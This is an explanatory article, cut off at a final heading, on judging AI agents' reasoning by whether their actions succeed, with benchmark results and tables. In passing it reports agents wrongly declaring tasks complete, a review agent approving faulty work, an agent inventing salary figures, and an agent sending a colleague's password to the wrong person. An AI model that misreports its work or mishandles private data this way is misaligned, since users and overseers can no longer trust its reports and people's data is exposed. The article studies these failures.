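# Validating an AI agent's reasoning by the success of its actions

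## Thoughts, actions and feedback: what the rule says

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, writes some text about what to do, and issues a command. The program carries out the command and gives the model the result to read. The text before the command is the agent's *thought*, and it may not make sense. One way to check a thought is by the result of the action it led to. If the action succeeds, the agent (or its developer) trusts the thought more, and if it fails, they treat the thought as unreliable. Versions of this rule appear in how agents recover from errors, in the notes they keep between tasks, and in how developers train them. It is harder to determine how much a success reveals about the reasoning behind it.

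### The agent loop

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text game that simulates a house. The agent has to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. It takes a soap bottle out of cabinet 1, puts it back, and writes a plan to look for the soap bar in the same cabinet, which doesn't contain one. The agent gets stuck in a loop and never finishes. When the researchers replaced the plan with a sentence about where the agent stood in relation to its goal, the agent looked elsewhere and completed the task.

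In this run, the environment is the simulated house. The thought is the written plan, the action is the command to go to cabinet 1, and the observation is the text that the game prints in reply. The outcome is the success or failure recorded for a single action or for the whole run. This run failed because the soap bar never reached the countertop. The verifier is the program that decides the outcome. The trajectory is the full record of thoughts, actions and observations, in order.

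Kim and colleagues describe the loop as two draws from the same model. At step *t*, the agent's context cₜ contains the task, everything that has happened so far and the latest observation. The model first draws a thought, τₜ ∼ π(· | cₜ), where π is the model's probabilities over what to write next. It then adds the thought to the context and draws an action, aₜ ∼ π(· | cₜ, τₜ). The environment returns a new observation and the loop starts again.

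The practice of interleaving thoughts with actions goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* treats a thought as a kind of action that changes nothing in the environment and so returns no observation. A thought can therefore be judged only through the actions it led to, which is why a rule is needed for passing the verdict back to it. On 134 ALFWorld games, the language model PaLM-540B succeeded 71% of the time with thoughts in its worked examples and 45% without them, taking the best of six prompts in each case. Those agents picked up the pattern from a few examples in a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that a current coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

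### The rule, and where the trust goes

The rule treats a thought as a conjecture at first, however confidently it is worded. Trust in the thought rises when the resulting actions succeed and falls when they fail.

A run in *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) illustrates both parts of the rule, with one action that fails and one that succeeds. The agent has to mix red and blue paint in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. It plans to pick up the liquid directly, but the environment rejects the command. The agent drops that plan and tries pouring the paint into a glass cup. This works, and the agent then trusts the new plan in the sense that it pours, mixes and finishes without stopping to reason again.

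In the paint run, trust is kept in the current context, where the model can read the failed command and the successful pour at the next step. Both normally disappear when the task ends. An agent can also keep trust in a store of lessons that outlasts the run. *RefRea*, by Mai, Yin and colleagues, for instance, moves a new lesson into a validated store once a positive reward follows it. The last place is the model's weights, which training adjusts so that the kinds of thought that preceded success become more likely. Yao and colleagues did a simple version of this in 2022, when they fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 trajectories that had ended in correct answers.

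The same mistake is harder to undo in some of these places than in others. If an agent wrongly trusts a thought in its context, the next observation may contradict it. A wrong lesson in a store will mislead later runs, but somebody can delete the text. A wrong habit in the weights can't be deleted this way, and it may show up in tasks that have little to do with the one where the agent learned it.

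### Three meanings of success

"The action succeeded" can mean that the action ran, that it had the effect the agent intended, or that the whole task got done. Actions often run without having the intended effect, or have that effect without completing the task.

Suppose an agent whose task calls for a bar of soap writes that there is soap in cabinet 1 and that it will take it. The command to pick up a soap bottle runs and has its intended effect, because the agent is now holding the bottle. But the agent is no closer to completing its task. If it trusts every thought whose action has the intended effect, it will now put more trust in a thought that confused a bottle with a bar.

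Running without an error is even weaker evidence. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) describes an agent, built on the model Qwen 3.6 27B, that uses a function to search for files. The function works at first, but then the environment changes and it starts returning empty results. The agent keeps calling it for several steps, each time with a new guess at the file's name. None of those calls crashed, so if running without an error were the test, each one would have confirmed the belief that the function still worked.

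A failed action can also be nearly right. In another of Kim and colleagues' runs, an agent that has to cool a lettuce issues the command to cool it with the fridge while standing at a countertop, and the game returns "Nothing happens." The agent then writes that it needs to be at the fridge, walks there, and issues the same command, which works. The first attempt had the right aim and lacked only a precondition, so marking the whole thought unreliable would have discarded the correct part along with the faulty one.

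An agent can say it has completed a task when it hasn't. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as the final state of the environment, so when an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, a web shop can show a confirmation page when no order has gone through. *CURA* (2026) quotes from six failed runs of an agent that operates a desktop computer. In five of them, the agent declared the task done, and in one of those five it had earlier written that it was going in circles.

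A claim that success has validated a thought is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of success. Task completion is usually the kind people care about, but it is known late and depends on many thoughts. The effect of a single action is more closely tied to the thought behind it but may have little to do with the goal.

### What the rule takes for granted

An outcome counts for or against a thought only if the thought produced the action, the action produced the outcome, and the verifier judged the outcome correctly.

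There is decent evidence that thoughts influence actions. Kim and colleagues stopped an agent in the middle of a task (heating an apple), gave it different thoughts, and compared the probabilities of its next action. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while wrong or conflicting thoughts shifted it towards unsuitable ones. They also measured entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a), over 134 ALFWorld tasks. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions and low when it concentrates it on one. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with them. In natural logarithms, that is roughly a drop from three or four equally likely options to little more than one.

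An agent with lower entropy is more decided, but not necessarily better. The same researchers found that their agent, even on the stronger GPT-4o, failed some tasks with thoughts that it solved without them.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and disputes that the thoughts explain ReAct's success. It found that performance depended on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on interleaving thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained. This doesn't directly contradict the apple experiment, since a thought can influence the next action while something else accounts for most of the success rate. But it is a problem for the rule, because if an agent would have succeeded with quite different text before its actions, its success is poor evidence for the text it wrote. Both findings come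 from older models that were prompted to reason but not trained to, and models with that training may depend more, or less, on their thoughts.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) allows for such a gap in its scoring. It tests whether an agent notices that its last action changed nothing, and gives top marks when the agent both recognises this in its thought and adapts. An agent that responds sensibly without mentioning the failure gets a middle mark, since its correct behaviour can't be attributed to the written thought.

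An action's outcome can depend on something other than the action. An agent that opens cabinets at random might find the soap bar in the first one. A tool can also stop working between calls, as it did for the agent that was searching for files, and then an earlier success is no guide to whether the next call will work.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer, and the test scored this as a failure. In another benchmark, tasks asked for a script without naming a file path, but the tests checked for it at one particular path, so an agent could fail through no fault of its own. In both cases, a simple application of the rule would mark down good reasoning. A false positive, where the verifier accepts a wrong result, would lead the rule to credit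 bad reasoning.

Suppose all three conditions hold: the thought caused the action, the action caused the success, and the success was real. The thought could still have been a bad one, because a bad reason can cause a good action. The remaining question is whether the reasoning was *sound*, meaning that it supported the action given what the agent knew before the outcome. Consider a house where the soap is kept in the kitchen. An agent that looks in the bathroom first is reasoning soundly, and not finding the soap there is a chance failure. If another agent goes to the kitchen because it misread "soap" as "soup", and finds the soap there, that is an unsound success.

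Unsound successes occur in practice. Yao and colleagues read 50 of ReAct's correct answers to questions that required several facts from Wikipedia, and judged that three of them (6%) rested on invented facts or reasoning. The figure was 14% for a model that reasoned without looking anything up. The samples are small, but they suggest that consulting an outside source makes unsound successes rarer without eliminating them.

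### Why not let the model check itself?

Yao and colleagues argued in 2022 that reasoning without acting is a "static black box" because the model works from its own internal picture, and a fact it invents at one step carries over into the next. Asking the model whether its reasoning is sound would be simpler than testing it through actions, but the same objection applies. The best-known test of self-checking came a year later.

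In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer questions, review their answers and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The researchers concluded that the models couldn't distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so prompting them to reconsider changed right answers as well as wrong ones.

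When the researchers used the correct answers to guide the process, GPT-4's score on the same maths problems rose to 97.5%. That figure is inflated because the answer key stopped the review as soon as an answer was right, so a correct answer could never get worse. Anyone who has the answer key also doesn't need the model. Checking against an environment is an attractive middle option. The environment has no list of correct thoughts, but it does respond to actions, and its response doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

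The 2023 result no longer holds in general. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran a similar procedure on five newer models and found that self-correction improved results on every benchmark when they pooled the models' results. The gains were very uneven and were largest on SAT problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check.

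| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, after review | Humanity's Last Exam, first answer | Humanity's Last Exam, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35.0% or just under | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions, and a model can't check most of those answers by rereading the question. Review also does more damage when answers are hard to check. On SAT, review turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases for any model. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model on SAT, started at 97% and reached 100%, so it had little to correct. Small models also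 seem to self-correct less accurately as their reasoning grows beyond some point, as *More Yap Less Meaning (2026)* reports.

Having something definite to check against seems to be what matters. In a SAT problem, the formula is on the page and serves as a verifier. An agent's task often provides nothing like it. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to clear a workbench holding a 50 kg cable spool, which is too heavy for it to lift alone. The instruction doesn't mention the weight, so the agent has to inspect the spool or try to lift it, and then act on the result. Weaker models repeat the failed grab and declare the task done. Among the more capable models, success rates ranged from 85% to 96% when the instruction spelled out the action, and from 29% to 53% when the task depended on unstated facts about the environment. The lower range comes from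 the benchmark's hardest category, which also requires tools and teamwork, so hidden facts probably explain only part of the drop.

Self-assessment has also remained a practical problem for people who build agents. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic reported that agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. The engineer added a second agent that clicked through the running application as a user would and filed bugs. This agent needed several rounds of tuning because at first it found real faults, then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. With Claude Opus 4.5, it caught meaningful problems throughout a build. With Opus 4.6, many tasks no longer needed it, and it was worth using only for the parts that were still at the edge of what the model could do alone.

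## Checking a thought against the next observation

An agent can test a thought before the task ends by checking it against the next observation. Suppose it writes that there is a lettuce in the fridge. When it opens the fridge, the list of contents should include a lettuce. If it does, the agent carries on; otherwise it has to revise the thought, and usually the steps that depended on it too.

Checking a thought against the next observation works only if some possible observations would contradict the thought. "I'll look around the kitchen" is compatible with almost any reply from the game. The basic ReAct loop also doesn't require the agent to write down what it expects to see, so the comparison may never happen.

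### Writing the expectation down

A text game prints a sentence after every command, but a robot arm that misses a block gets no such message. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) added text feedback for a language model that planned robots' actions. The feedback included scene descriptions, input from people, and reports from success detectors, which judge whether the last action worked. Like other verifiers, these detectors can be wrong. The model needed no extra training, and with the feedback, robots completed more instructions in simulated and real tabletop tasks and in a real kitchen.

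*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, also 2023) has the agent state its expectations in advance. The model writes its plan as a Python program divided into sub-goals, each ending with an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. When an observation matches the plan ("in-plan" feedback), the agent only extracts details that later steps need, such as which numbered lettuce is on the countertop. When an observation departs from the plan ("out-of-plan" feedback), the model rewrites the plan.

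In one example, the agent has to put a clean lettuce on a dining table. It planned to find the lettuce and clean it in the sink, but left out picking the lettuce up and walking to the sink. The assertion required the word "clean" to appear in the game's reply, and the word was missing. The program stopped and gave the model a report of where the agent was, what it was holding (nothing) and its last three interactions. The model added the missing steps and resumed from the step that had failed.

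With GPT-3, AdaPlanner completed 91.8% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, against 61.9% for ReAct, and its runs averaged 15.6 steps against 25.8. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the assertions. With GPT-3.5, success fell from 81% to 46% when the model planned in ordinary language instead of code, but that change may have removed the assertions as well. An assertion also checks only the conditions the model wrote into it. If the agent had picked up and cleaned the wrong vegetable, the word "clean" would still have appeared.

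### Thoughts that lose track of the situation

A thought can be wrong about the present as well as the future. Kim and colleagues call a thought *ungrounded* when it is disconnected from the state of the environment, as when their agent kept going back to a cabinet with no soap bar in it, or when an agent believes it is holding something it isn't. They say these failures happen because the agent doesn't keep a consistent picture of where it has been and what it has, and because it plans the next step without regard to the goal.

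An ungrounded thought can also weaken the check. The researchers concluded from the apple experiment that a model given a structured thought relies mainly on that thought and much less on the history before it. If so, a false thought can outweigh the observations that contradict it. But the experiment tested a small model at a single moment in one task, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

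It would help explain why thinking sometimes makes an agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved. Thinking still helped on balance. With GPT-4o, the ReAct agent solved 12 more of the 134 ALFWorld tasks than an agent that wrote no thoughts.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, ReflAct, changes the instruction so that the agent has to reflect on its state in relation to the task goal before each action. A ReAct agent might write that it has found a spray bottle and needs to take it. A ReflAct agent writes that it is at cabinet 2 and has found the spray bottle, which brings it closer to its goal of placing the bottle on the toilet. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed.

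| Model | ALFWorld, no thoughts | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, ReflAct | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% | 53.1% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% | 27.5% | 33.2% |

The gains are uneven. The smallest model's success rate on ALFWorld doubled, while GPT-4o-mini gained nothing on ScienceWorld. On Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, GPT-4o went from 20% to 35%. ReflAct also didn't seem to introduce new failures on ALFWorld, since it solved every task that both of the other agents solved.

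Repeating facts doesn't explain the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B completed 28.4% of the ALFWorld tasks when it only stated its current state before acting and 20.9% when it only stated the goal, both below ReAct's 29.1%. It completed 39.6% when it stated both and then reasoned about the next action, but 60.5% when it related its state to the goal.

With ReflAct, the agent writes a statement that may contradict or explain the next observation, though it doesn't have to predict anything. One agent tried to cool a lettuce with a distant fridge, and the game returned "Nothing happens." The agent had just written that it was at the countertop, which explained why the action failed.

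It is less clear that the new thoughts are sounder. The researchers define the best thought as the one that leads to the most reward:

τ* = argmax over τ of E[ G | c, τ ]

Here c is the agent's context and G is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. By this definition, a false thought that happened to produce the best action would be optimal. Success rates measure how useful thoughts are, but can't show on their own that the thoughts were true.

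### Failed actions that return no error

Some failed actions produce no error message. For example, a click lands on the unresponsive edge of a button, a page is slow to load, or the model types "113" for a button labelled "a113". The agent then has to notice that the screen looks the same as before.

*MIRAGE-Bench* tests this with snapshots from agents' runs. Some come from a simulated company in which the agent messages its colleagues. The researchers found steps where the agent switches from one colleague's chat to another's, and replaced the observation after the switch with the one before it. They then asked each model for its next thought and action, and had another model, o4-mini, score the answer.

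One of their examples shows the danger. An agent had to notify several employees that their passwords were invalid. It tried to open Mark Johnson's chat, but the attempt failed and the screen still showed the chat with Mike Chen. The agent assumed it had switched and sent Mark's password to Mike.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on these tests, but in 20.5% of cases it still carried on as if the failed action had worked. The figure was 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38.5% for GPT-4o and 56.4% for two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. These are all fairly old models. Small differences between them mean little, because o4-mini, which did the scoring, agreed with human labels on only about 76% of a 160-case sample from across the benchmark.

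Error messages seem to help, though less than one might hope. Eleven of the 13 models did better in another part of the benchmark, where the environment had explicitly reported the agent's earlier mistakes, but GPT-4o still made a clear error of this kind 31.1% of the time. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

Noticing the problem isn't always enough. One agent recognised that it couldn't get the chat program to work, then filled in a project plan with typical salaries it had made up, although it had been told to get the information from colleagues.

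### Facts the agent never looks up

An observation can match an agent's expectation even when that expectation rests on a mistaken thought. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian et al., 2026) describes a user who asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already contains three other things, but the agent places the order without looking in the cart. The shop accepts the order, as the agent expected, so the agent has no reason to doubt its belief that the cart matched the list.

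The researchers studied failures of this kind in *write actions*, which change something in the environment and are often hard to undo. They took 30 failed runs from each of two benchmarks, ALFWorld and AppWorld (a simulation of nine everyday apps), all by a ReAct agent using GPT-5-mini. In 8 ALFWorld runs and 11 AppWorld runs, the agent had never obtained the information it needed. In one of these runs, the agent had to delete a payment card from every app, but it deleted the card from one and never checked the others. In another 20 ALFWorld runs and 10 AppWorld runs, the agent already had the information in its context but acted against it. A matching script labelled the ALFWorld runs and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the AppWorld ones, so the exact split is uncertain, but missing and overlooked facts caused many of the failures.

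ACCORD runs the check before the action. Whenever the agent proposes a write action, a second agent pauses the action, rereads the trajectory and looks up missing facts with read-only commands. It then approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the main agent receives the conflicting evidence but not the second agent's opinion of it.

On the harder AppWorld tasks, this raised completion from 42.0% to 62.6% with GPT-5-mini, and from 73.4% to 84.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-5-mini it also solved 85 of 109 ALFWorld tasks, up from 77. Self-Refine, in which the model reviews each proposed write action without looking anything up, lowered GPT-5-mini's score to 40.1% on the harder AppWorld tasks and to 68 of 109 on ALFWorld. Jiang and colleagues found that the model often made false assumptions about the environment in these reviews and then confidently rejected actions because of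 them.

Much of ACCORD's gain came from prompting the main agent to explore before starting and to read the actual content of things instead of guessing. Together, these two prompts brought GPT-5-mini to 60.4% on the harder tasks. Running a second agent before every write action then added only 2.2 percentage points on those tasks and 6.0 on the easier ones.

Used alone, the prompt to explore first slightly lowered the score on the easier tasks, from 63.7% to 61.9%. The researchers think that facts the agent gathers at the start get buried by the time it needs them. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GroundAct when they gave agents a complete description of the environment. Qwen2.5-72B improved from 56.4% to 84.0% on tasks that required it to find a tool, but fell from 65.4% to 42.5% on tasks where it had to realise that it needed a partner, apparently because irrelevant details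 obscured the one that mattered. Collecting more observations is therefore not a reliable way to test a thought. When the agent makes a decision, it needs the particular fact that could prove the thought wrong.

### Delayed effects and other causes

The check also assumes that what the agent sees next results from its last action. An agent that turns up the heating and reads the thermometer a second later will see no change, and may wrongly conclude that the heating is broken. If the temperature rises an hour later, the sun might have caused it.

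*Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) proposes that agents experiment when it is unclear what an action did. If an action seems to have no effect, the agent waits longer or looks more widely before giving up on it. If several things might have caused a change, the agent strengthens, weakens or switches off one of them and checks whether the result changes.

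To test the second idea, Su built a simulated environment in which three factors each caused one result and the rest were distractions. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had to work out which factor caused a particular result. Over about 20 trials, it needed an average of 2.95 queries when it could switch factors on and off, and 5.29 when it could only watch them change at random, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). The worst case was 6 queries with intervention and 16 without.

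The finding is plausible, since experimenters usually separate causes from coincidences by intervening. But the environment was very simple. Each cause had exactly one effect, which appeared whenever the cause was switched on, so the experiment provides little evidence about delayed effects.

Another of Su's experiments involved no actions. The model read a text about an inventive child and had to explain what made the child inventive. Over 39 trials, its answers were closer to a reference explanation when prompted to focus on how the child differed from classmates (an average similarity of 0.37, against 0.29). Similar wording is weak evidence that the model had identified a cause.

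Su also assumes that every action changes the environment in some way that the agent can observe. The failed clicks in MIRAGE-Bench are a problem for this assumption. An agent that missed the button could keep waiting for an effect that will never come.

### Replanning after every step

AdaPlanner keeps its plan until an assertion fails, whereas the agent in *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (RAFA; Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes a new plan at every step. The language model proposes several actions, predicts the state each would lead to, repeats this for a few steps ahead, and estimates which sequence is best. The agent carries out only the first action of that sequence, records what happened, and plans again from the new state. A bad prediction about a later step does less damage because the agent replans before reaching it.

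One example is the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 2, 5, 8 and 11, the agent starts with 11 − 5 = 6, which leaves 2, 6 and 8. It then plans to use 2 × 2 = 4, although there is only one 2. The environment rejects this, and the agent records that it used the 2 twice. On its next attempt it finds 8 ÷ 2 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24.

The agent stores every result, but it brings new results into its reasoning only when a "switching condition" holds. In noughts and crosses, the condition holds if the agent wrongly predicted the board, the opponent's move or the status of the game. In ALFWorld, it holds after 20 failures in a row, which is a much cruder test.

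RAFA reached 99.3% on ALFWorld over repeated attempts, although AdaPlanner did better on the first attempt. RAFA also played noughts and crosses against GPT-4, moving second. It won 10% of games at first, half after five rounds of learning, and all of them after seven. Perfect play leads to a draw, so an agent that always wins from second position has learned to exploit its opponent's mistakes. Its predictions were accurate for that opponent and might fail against a better one.

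Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee about *regret*, the reward that the agent loses by not knowing the best way to act from the start. Over T steps, they define it as

R(T) = E[ Σ ( V*(sₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ) ) ]

where V*(sₜ) is the future reward that the best policy would expect from the state at step t, and Vₜ(sₜ) is what the agent's current policy would expect. Under their assumptions, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T. The average loss per step therefore shrinks as the agent gains experience, and halves each time the number of steps quadruples.

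The assumptions are demanding. The environment must follow fixed rules, and the agent must see its state and receive a reward after every step. Given any history, the language model must predict the next state and reward exactly as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would, though the researchers show that they can relax this requirement if they accept an extra error term. The planner must find a nearly optimal plan from those predictions. How much the agent can learn from an observation mustn't change too abruptly as it learns. What the agent learns on the path it takes must also carry over to the path it should have taken. Two variants of RAFA avoid this last assumption by exploring more, but the researchers leave practical versions of them to future work.

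A model that overlooks a failed click is far from an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why replanning could work than for guaranteeing how any real agent will perform. The guarantee also covers only reward, not whether the agent's thoughts are sound.

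## Keeping a strategy after it succeeds

Under the rule, an agent keeps the strategies that led to success as lessons for later runs. If it stored every thought, it would soon accumulate a lot of bad advice.

### Early versions

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent attempt the same task several times. After a failed attempt, a language model wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong, and the agent read its last few explanations before trying again. The agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld games over 12 rounds of attempts.

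For programming problems, the agent couldn't see the official tests, so it wrote up to six of its own to check its code. If the code passed them all, the agent submitted it. Otherwise it reflected on the failure and tried again. Because the model wrote these tests itself, they could be wrong.

How much this mattered depended on the problems. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 solved 80.1% in one attempt and 91.0% with Reflexion. On MBPP, a similar set, its score fell from 80.1% to 77.1% with Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to false positives, which are wrong solutions that pass the agent's tests. Solutions that passed were wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP. Passing wrong code does more harm than rejecting correct code, because the agent stops working as soon as its tests pass. If a bad test rejects correct code, the agent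 can still notice the mistake and leave the code alone.

But false positives can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers translated MBPP into Rust, about 16% of the solutions that passed were again wrong, yet Reflexion raised the score from 70.9% to 75.4%. Perhaps it had more room to improve the score because GPT-4 initially made more mistakes in Rust.

Unreliable tests were also better than none. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with both tests and reflection. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't detect when its code was already correct and kept making harmful edits.

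*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent for the video game Minecraft that stores its successes, whereas Reflexion's lessons come from failures. The agent writes a short program for a task such as crafting a stone shovel, runs it, and revises it using feedback from the game. A separate copy of GPT-4 checks whether the program achieved the task. If it did, the agent adds the program to a library and can later retrieve it or build larger programs from it.

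In a new Minecraft world, the agent needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting for each of four unfamiliar tasks with the library, and 26 to 36 without it. When the researchers removed the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. But the critic also suggested improvements and signalled when the agent should move on, so this drop doesn't show how much the library gained from admitting only confirmed programs. The critic also made mistakes, sometimes failing to recognise that a piece of spider string meant the agent had beaten a spider.

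*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to websites. After each task, if a language model judges that the run succeeded, the agent turns the run into a general routine by replacing details such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product. The agent can also use old routines to build new ones. For example, after it learned to find a place on a map by name, it used those steps to learn how to look up the place's zip code. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on realistic websites, the agent completed 35.5% of tasks with GPT-4, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that had no human-written routines.

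*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the history of agent memory as a move from saving whole trajectories, to correcting them, then to extracting general strategies from many of them. As the stored text becomes more general, a mistake in it can affect more tasks.

### RefRea's two stores

RefRea, by Mai and colleagues, is the clearest algorithm for the rule. They object that in Reflexion one model both writes and uses the reflections, so the model may reinforce its own biased reflections. RefRea therefore separates lessons that were followed by a reward from those that weren't, and adds a second model to check the agent's actions.

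RefRea keeps new lessons in an exploratory store and trusted lessons in a validated store. The *reasoning model* reads both stores and chooses the agent's actions. The *reference model* reads only the validated store and proposes an action for comparison, but the agent never carries it out.

At fixed intervals, a language model reads the run so far and writes a new lesson for the exploratory store. If an action then earns a reward rₜ greater than zero, the program updates the stores:

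Validated ← Validated ∪ Exploratory

Exploratory ← ∅

In words, every lesson in the exploratory store moves to the validated store, and the exploratory store is empty again.

Before each action, the program also compares the two models' proposals. It converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computes the similarity of the two lists, δₜ. If δₜ is below a threshold (0.8 in the main design), the program deletes the newest exploratory lesson and asks the reasoning model for another action. It does this up to five times, then uses whatever action it has.

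In one of the researchers' examples, a ScienceWorld task, the agent has to find an animal and put it in an orange box without being told where the animal is. The agent checks the art studio and finds nothing. Suppose it then writes a lesson (invented here for illustration) to visit every room once before returning to any. Given this lesson, the reasoning model proposes going to the kitchen. If the reference model also proposes the kitchen, the lesson is kept and the agent goes there. The agent works through the rooms, finds the animal outside and earns some points. The lesson then moves to the validated store, which both models can access. In the actual run, RefRea put the animal in the box and scored 100 in under 30 steps. ReAct kept returning to rooms it had already searched, and scored 75 in over 50 steps without finishing.

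The table gives average scores out of 100 on 30 types of ScienceWorld task, all with the model Qwen2-72B. The researchers grouped the tasks by how many steps an ideal solution takes.

| Tasks | ReAct | Reflexion | RefRea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 18.03 | 35.83 | 38.10 |
| Medium | 39.08 | 55.90 | 62.67 |
| Long | 42.17 | 40.00 | 56.36 |
| All | 33.30 | 42.87 | 51.95 |

RefRea's advantage over Reflexion is largest on long tasks and small on short ones. The averages need a little caution because the paper's separate scores for the 30 task types average about 36 for ReAct instead of 33.3, although the ranking stays the same. The researchers also tried only three variants of each task. On six tasks with a newer model, Qwen3-32B, RefRea scored 78.56, against 69.45 for Reflexion and 56.0 for ReAct.

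They then removed parts of the system and tested it on three tasks.

| Version | Score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 42.44 | 30.1 |
| Reflexion | 47.55 | 25.8 |
| RefRea without the reference model | 50.33 | 27.6 |
| RefRea with lessons hidden from the reasoning model | 45.78 | 22.8 |
| Full RefRea | 58.11 | 19.2 |

Both the lessons and the reference model seem to help, though the evidence comes from only three tasks. But the experiment had no version that promoted lessons regardless of reward, so it doesn't measure how much the agent gained by waiting for a success. The missing comparison matters because the reasoning model reads both stores anyway, so promotion only lets the reference model read a lesson and protects that lesson from deletion.

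### What a reward promotes

A reward in RefRea promotes every lesson in the exploratory store, whether or not the lesson contributed. One of Shinn and colleagues' ALFWorld examples shows why this is a problem, although Reflexion has no validated store. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, then walked to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. After failing, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1.

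On its next attempt, the agent went to desk 1, picked up the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded. The location of the lamp was useful, but the advice about the order was not, and the agent took the mug first again instead of following it. Under RefRea's rule, the success would still have validated the whole reflection.

RefRea's timing can make this worse. In the published algorithm, the agent chooses an action, writes a new lesson if one is due, and then carries out the action. If the action earns a reward, the program promotes the new lesson too, even though the agent chose the action before the lesson existed. According to the paper's text, the program should promote lessons when the behaviour they guided earns a reward, so the actual code may avoid this. But the published algorithm has no way to tell which lessons guided which actions, so it can't enforce that rule.

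An agent can also earn reward without finishing the task. ScienceWorld gives points for partial progress, which is how ReAct scored 75 without putting the animal in the box. A lesson can therefore count as validated even when the run fails.

The published algorithm has no step for removing a lesson from the validated store, even if the agent follows the lesson ten more times and fails each time. The damage may be limited, because the algorithm starts each task with empty stores and carries them over only to repeated attempts at that task, but it would be more of a problem in a store that lasted for months.

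An experiment in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) shows how removing a false lesson can help an agent. The researchers studied agents that built towers of blocks and kept notes in memory files. One agent wrote in its notes that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers found this false belief and erased every mention of it, the agent built significantly taller towers. Some later systems keep a reliability score for each lesson, so that failures can count against it.

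RefRea deletes new lessons for disagreeing with the reference model, which can happen before the agent has tried them. When a task begins, the validated store is empty, so the reference model proposes what it would do without any lessons. A new lesson that leads to a very different action will probably fail the comparison, even though a lesson has to change what the agent does in order to correct a mistake.

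The comparison also weakens the evidence from success. If a lesson survives because the agent would have done much the same without it, the reward that follows is little evidence of the lesson's value. A trial would reveal the most about lessons that change the agent's behavior, but those are the most likely to be rejected before they are tried.

The reference model still has some use. On two tasks, scores generally rose as the researchers raised the similarity threshold, peaked at around 0.8 and then fell slightly. Agreement between the models may prevent erratic actions, which is valuable in a long task. But agreement with a cautious model is different from success in the environment, and RefRea tests a lesson for success only after it has passed the test for agreement.

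### Turning whole runs into lessons

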